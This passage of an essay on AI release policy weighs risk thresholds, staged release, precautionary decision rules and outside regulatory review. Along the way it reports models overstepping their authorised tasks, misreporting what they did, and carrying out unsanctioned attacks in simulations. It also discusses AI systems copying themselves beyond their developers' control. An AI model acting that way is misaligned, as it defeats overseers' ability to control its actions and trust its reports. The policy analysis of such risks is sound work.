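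The developer would still have to prove that the risk is below the threshold. If the threshold were 1 in 100,000 a year, proving this from a clean record alone would take about 300,000 independent system-years. Nuclear engineers avoid needing such a long record by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and *Affirmative safety* cites the resulting standard that damage to a reactor's core should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Actual meltdowns have been more frequent, with at least five in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, though most of those reactors were designed before regulators adopted the standard. An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates, so developers tend to set thresholds for what a model can do in tests, which they can observe, and rely on judgement to connect the test results with a probability of catastrophe.

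OpenAI applied such a threshold in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had earlier described Astra as state-of-the-art in areas including software engineering and science. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI's published reasons concerned these failures, and it did not need to estimate what users would lose without the model.

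The refusal was quick and understandable, though Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But requiring each model only to be no worse than the last is a weak threshold if the last one was risky, because the company can then stay at a high level of risk indefinitely. The day before Jackson's article, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

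### Releasing in stages

A developer who cannot estimate the risk in advance can release the model to a few people and learn from what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give this idea a formal basis. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may cause a disaster. Society does not know whether it will, but becomes more confident that it won't as time passes without one. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one.

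In this model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the damage would be proportional to the technology's gains, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. The potential damage grows along with the gains, so it matters more to learn about the danger before everyone depends on the technology. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. The model can guide the direction of policy, but it does not provide a timetable for any real system.

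The value of a staged release depends on whether the first stage reveals the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hypothetical model has a hidden flaw that would add 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Without the flaw, the model adds no risk. Releasing it to all users for two years brings $20 billion in benefits and an expected loss of $20 billion, so the release only breaks even. The developer could instead give the model to 1% of users for six months and withdraw it if the flaw shows up.

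| Plan over two years | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | $20 billion | $20 billion | $0 |
| Staged, with an 80% chance of finding the flaw | $13.9 billion | $3.1 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Staged, with a 20% chance of finding the flaw | $14.8 billion | $12.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Staged, with an 80% chance, but the flaw is fully dangerous from the start | $13.9 billion | $8 billion | $5.9 billion |
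| Staged, with an 80% chance, but copies escape and nobody can recall them | $13.9 billion | $15.1 billion | −$1.2 billion |

In the first three rows, the risk is proportional to the number of users. Staging the release turns it from doubtful to good when the developer is likely to find the flaw and can still act on it. In the last row, the developer finds the flaw just as often, but withdrawing the model takes it away only from legitimate users.

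Some harms can be reversed with reasonable effort. A developer can correct bad advice or a faulty update, and a software company can fix a weakness that a model has exposed. But nobody can take back model weights after thieves or the developer have distributed them, or make an attacker forget how to build a weapon. It may also be impossible to get rid of an engineered virus that is spreading between people, or an AI system that has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. Even revealing that a capability exists can be irreversible, because rivals then know it is worth pursuing.

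Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview suited the main risk it was meant to reduce, cyberattacks, because each software weakness that its partners fixed left attackers less to exploit with a similar model later. The same fixes also benefited the partners. Biology has no equivalent, because defenders cannot repair everyone's immune system before the model becomes widely available.

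The restricted stage was less useful as a test of misuse because Anthropic chose partners it trusted, and their good behaviour is almost no evidence of what millions of strangers would do. Before each expansion, a developer would have to show that the next group resembles the last one in relevant ways, or test the differences separately. It would also have to show that warning signs would appear before a catastrophe. In the example above, even a flawed model has only about a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe in six months of full use, so the developer would have to look for smaller failures and know which of them are connected with the catastrophe.

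The first stage also starts before customers have access, because a developer's own staff use a model first. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A model that helps design its successor can do harm or pass on its faults even if no customer ever uses it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later ones. Two weeks is enough time to run tests, but probably not to discover a fault that appears only in long projects.

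Staged release usually fails because the developer expands access on a schedule, whatever the evidence shows. If the developer has already announced the date of the next stage, inconclusive results will look like permission to continue. The developer can prevent this by writing down beforehand what would stop the expansion and who has the authority to stop it. This commitment is hard to keep when a competitor releases a similar model to everyone partway through.

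### Choosing the least bad worst case

Precautionary rules do not require probabilities. The simplest, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If releasing a model could kill everyone and withholding it could at worst deprive users of $10 billion, a developer following maximin would withhold it.

Cass Sunstein, who succeeded Dudley as head of the office that reviews US regulations, has long criticised stronger versions of precaution. Taken literally, a rule against creating serious risks forbids both a new medicine, which may have side effects, and a ban on it, which may let patients die. Yet in *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) defends the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst case, in a few circumstances. In some of these, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reach the same answer, because the worst outcome is likely enough or bad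 enough. The rule matters more when the tail of possible losses is fat, as in the dismal theorem, or when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein is wary of using it if the precaution is very expensive or would give up a chance of an extraordinary gain.

Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, adds the philosopher John Rawls's condition that the people choosing should care relatively little about gains above what they can secure by playing safe. This condition often holds when benefits are spread thinly across many people. In the earlier breakdown of the hypothetical model's users, 45 million people gained only $2 a year over the next-best product, and few of them would risk a catastrophe for that. Someone with a fatal disease that a more advanced AI might cure would care much more about the gain. Precaution is therefore easier to defend for a slightly better general-purpose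 model than for one that could transform medicine.

However, the maximin rule cannot decide the running example. The catastrophe can happen even without the model, so the worst outcome is the same whether or not the developer releases it. The rule favors one option only if release makes a worse outcome possible, such as losing control of a system more capable than any other. A developer could therefore escape the rule by pointing to a rival with an equally dangerous model, even if releasing its own would double the probability of catastrophe.

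One repair is to compare regrets. For each way the world might be, the decision-maker works out each option's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best option available, and then chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the hypothetical model would cause a catastrophe that otherwise would not happen, releasing it is $10 trillion worse than withholding it. If the model is harmless, withholding it is $10 billion worse than releasing it. Under this rule, the decision-maker withholds the model. But if someone adds the possibility that the model would help scientists stop a pandemic costing $10 trillion, both options have the same maximum regret, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other.

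The result therefore depends on which possibilities the decision-maker takes seriously. Gardiner would admit only realistic ones, but judging what is realistic requires some of the probabilities that the rule was supposed to avoid. A developer facing a precautionary regulator would have to show that the release creates no new and credible worst case, or that the evidence about its probability is good enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This at least gives the developer a reason to investigate the risk, whereas under a rule based on its own best estimate, it may benefit from investigating less thoroughly.

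A precaution can also cause deaths that its supporters do not notice. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimate that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. Their comparison does not count any accident that the shutdown may have prevented. The deaths from cold were spread over many cities and hard to trace to a policy. If a developer withheld a useful model, the lost benefits would be similarly spread out and hard to trace.

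### Giving the decision to someone else

These rules leave open who applies them. When OpenAI shelved Astra, Jackson approved of the decision but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to make it, mainly because developers have strong financial incentives to have the best model on the market, and competitors who are behind have even more reason to ignore warnings. A careful company's refusal to release a model also protects nobody if a rival releases an equally dangerous one the next month.

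Amodei made a similar argument about his own industry in November 2026, when he proposed five principles for US legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, or further training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
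- Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build the next, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days.
- Further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This would remedy some weaknesses in Anthropic's own risk-benefit determinations. METR needed evidence from outside Anthropic's report to accept one of the report's ratings, and an evaluator inside the company could collect such evidence before release. Amodei also wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. If that process included a right to challenge decisions in court, a challenge could expose poor reasoning, as one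 did for chromium trioxide.

The proposal has no benefit test. A developer would have to convince the testers that the risk is not "unacceptable", and officials would have to decide whether that word means a fixed threshold or depends on the model's benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that failing to build AI deprives people of its benefits and that building it too fast is reckless. An outside body would face the same dilemma with no agreed way to resolve it.

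The wording of a legal standard can determine whether it covers unlikely catastrophes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The hypothetical model with an added yearly risk of 0.05 percentage points might well pass this test despite an expected cost of $5 billion a year, because a catastrophe expected once in 2,000 years is hard to call imminent.

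In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says Anthropic's leaked draft would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Gold (2026) describes the company as on the defensive in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and Stanciuc (2026) reports that it promised changes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei's essay the following month refers to an "unacceptable" risk without requiring it to be imminent, which would give officials more room to act.

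David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that adapt many small models could not absorb them. Suppose assessments, testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year. That is 1% of annual profit for a developer with a $5 billion profit, but five times the annual profit of a developer that makes $10 million.

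Sacks is right about the arithmetic, but the conclusion depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, and legislators could exempt small developers by revenue, as California's SB 53 does for its most extensive duties. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The more serious sign of capture is in the October draft, which would have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again may still be reluctant to report bad news. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the details of his plan, and some of them, such as the power to block training, would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone.

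Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. Liability needs no forecast of risks or benefits, and a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. This works for ordinary harms, but the $500 billion developer described earlier could cover at most 5% of a $10 trillion loss, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

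Outside approval also takes time. If a review delayed the hypothetical model by 90 days, users would lose about $250 million of the $1 billion a year that the model adds over the next-best product. The review would make up for that loss if it lowered the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.0025 percentage points. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw that would add 0.05 points to that probability over a year, and reviewers find half of these flaws. Review would then lower the probability by an average of 0.0025 points, just enough to offset the cost of the delay. A review that is only a formality would cost users the same amount without reducing the risk. A delay can matter much more to a developer than to users. Lotz reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's recent six-week postponement of its next model's training "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely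 more than a few months apart.

As of early December 2026, no outside body in the United States has this power over general releases. Developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and VandeHei and Allen count no new laws since then. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes California proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass.

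Officials at such a body would have their own incentives. They would be blamed for a catastrophe caused by a model they had approved, while the 50 million people who each lost $20 because of a refusal would probably never know it. This would make officials more cautious than a net-benefit test requires. Pressure from a large company, or from a government that wants to stay ahead of China, would make them less cautious. Publishing the estimated benefits and risks behind each decision would make both kinds of bias easier to detect, even where the estimates were too uncertain to settle the decision.
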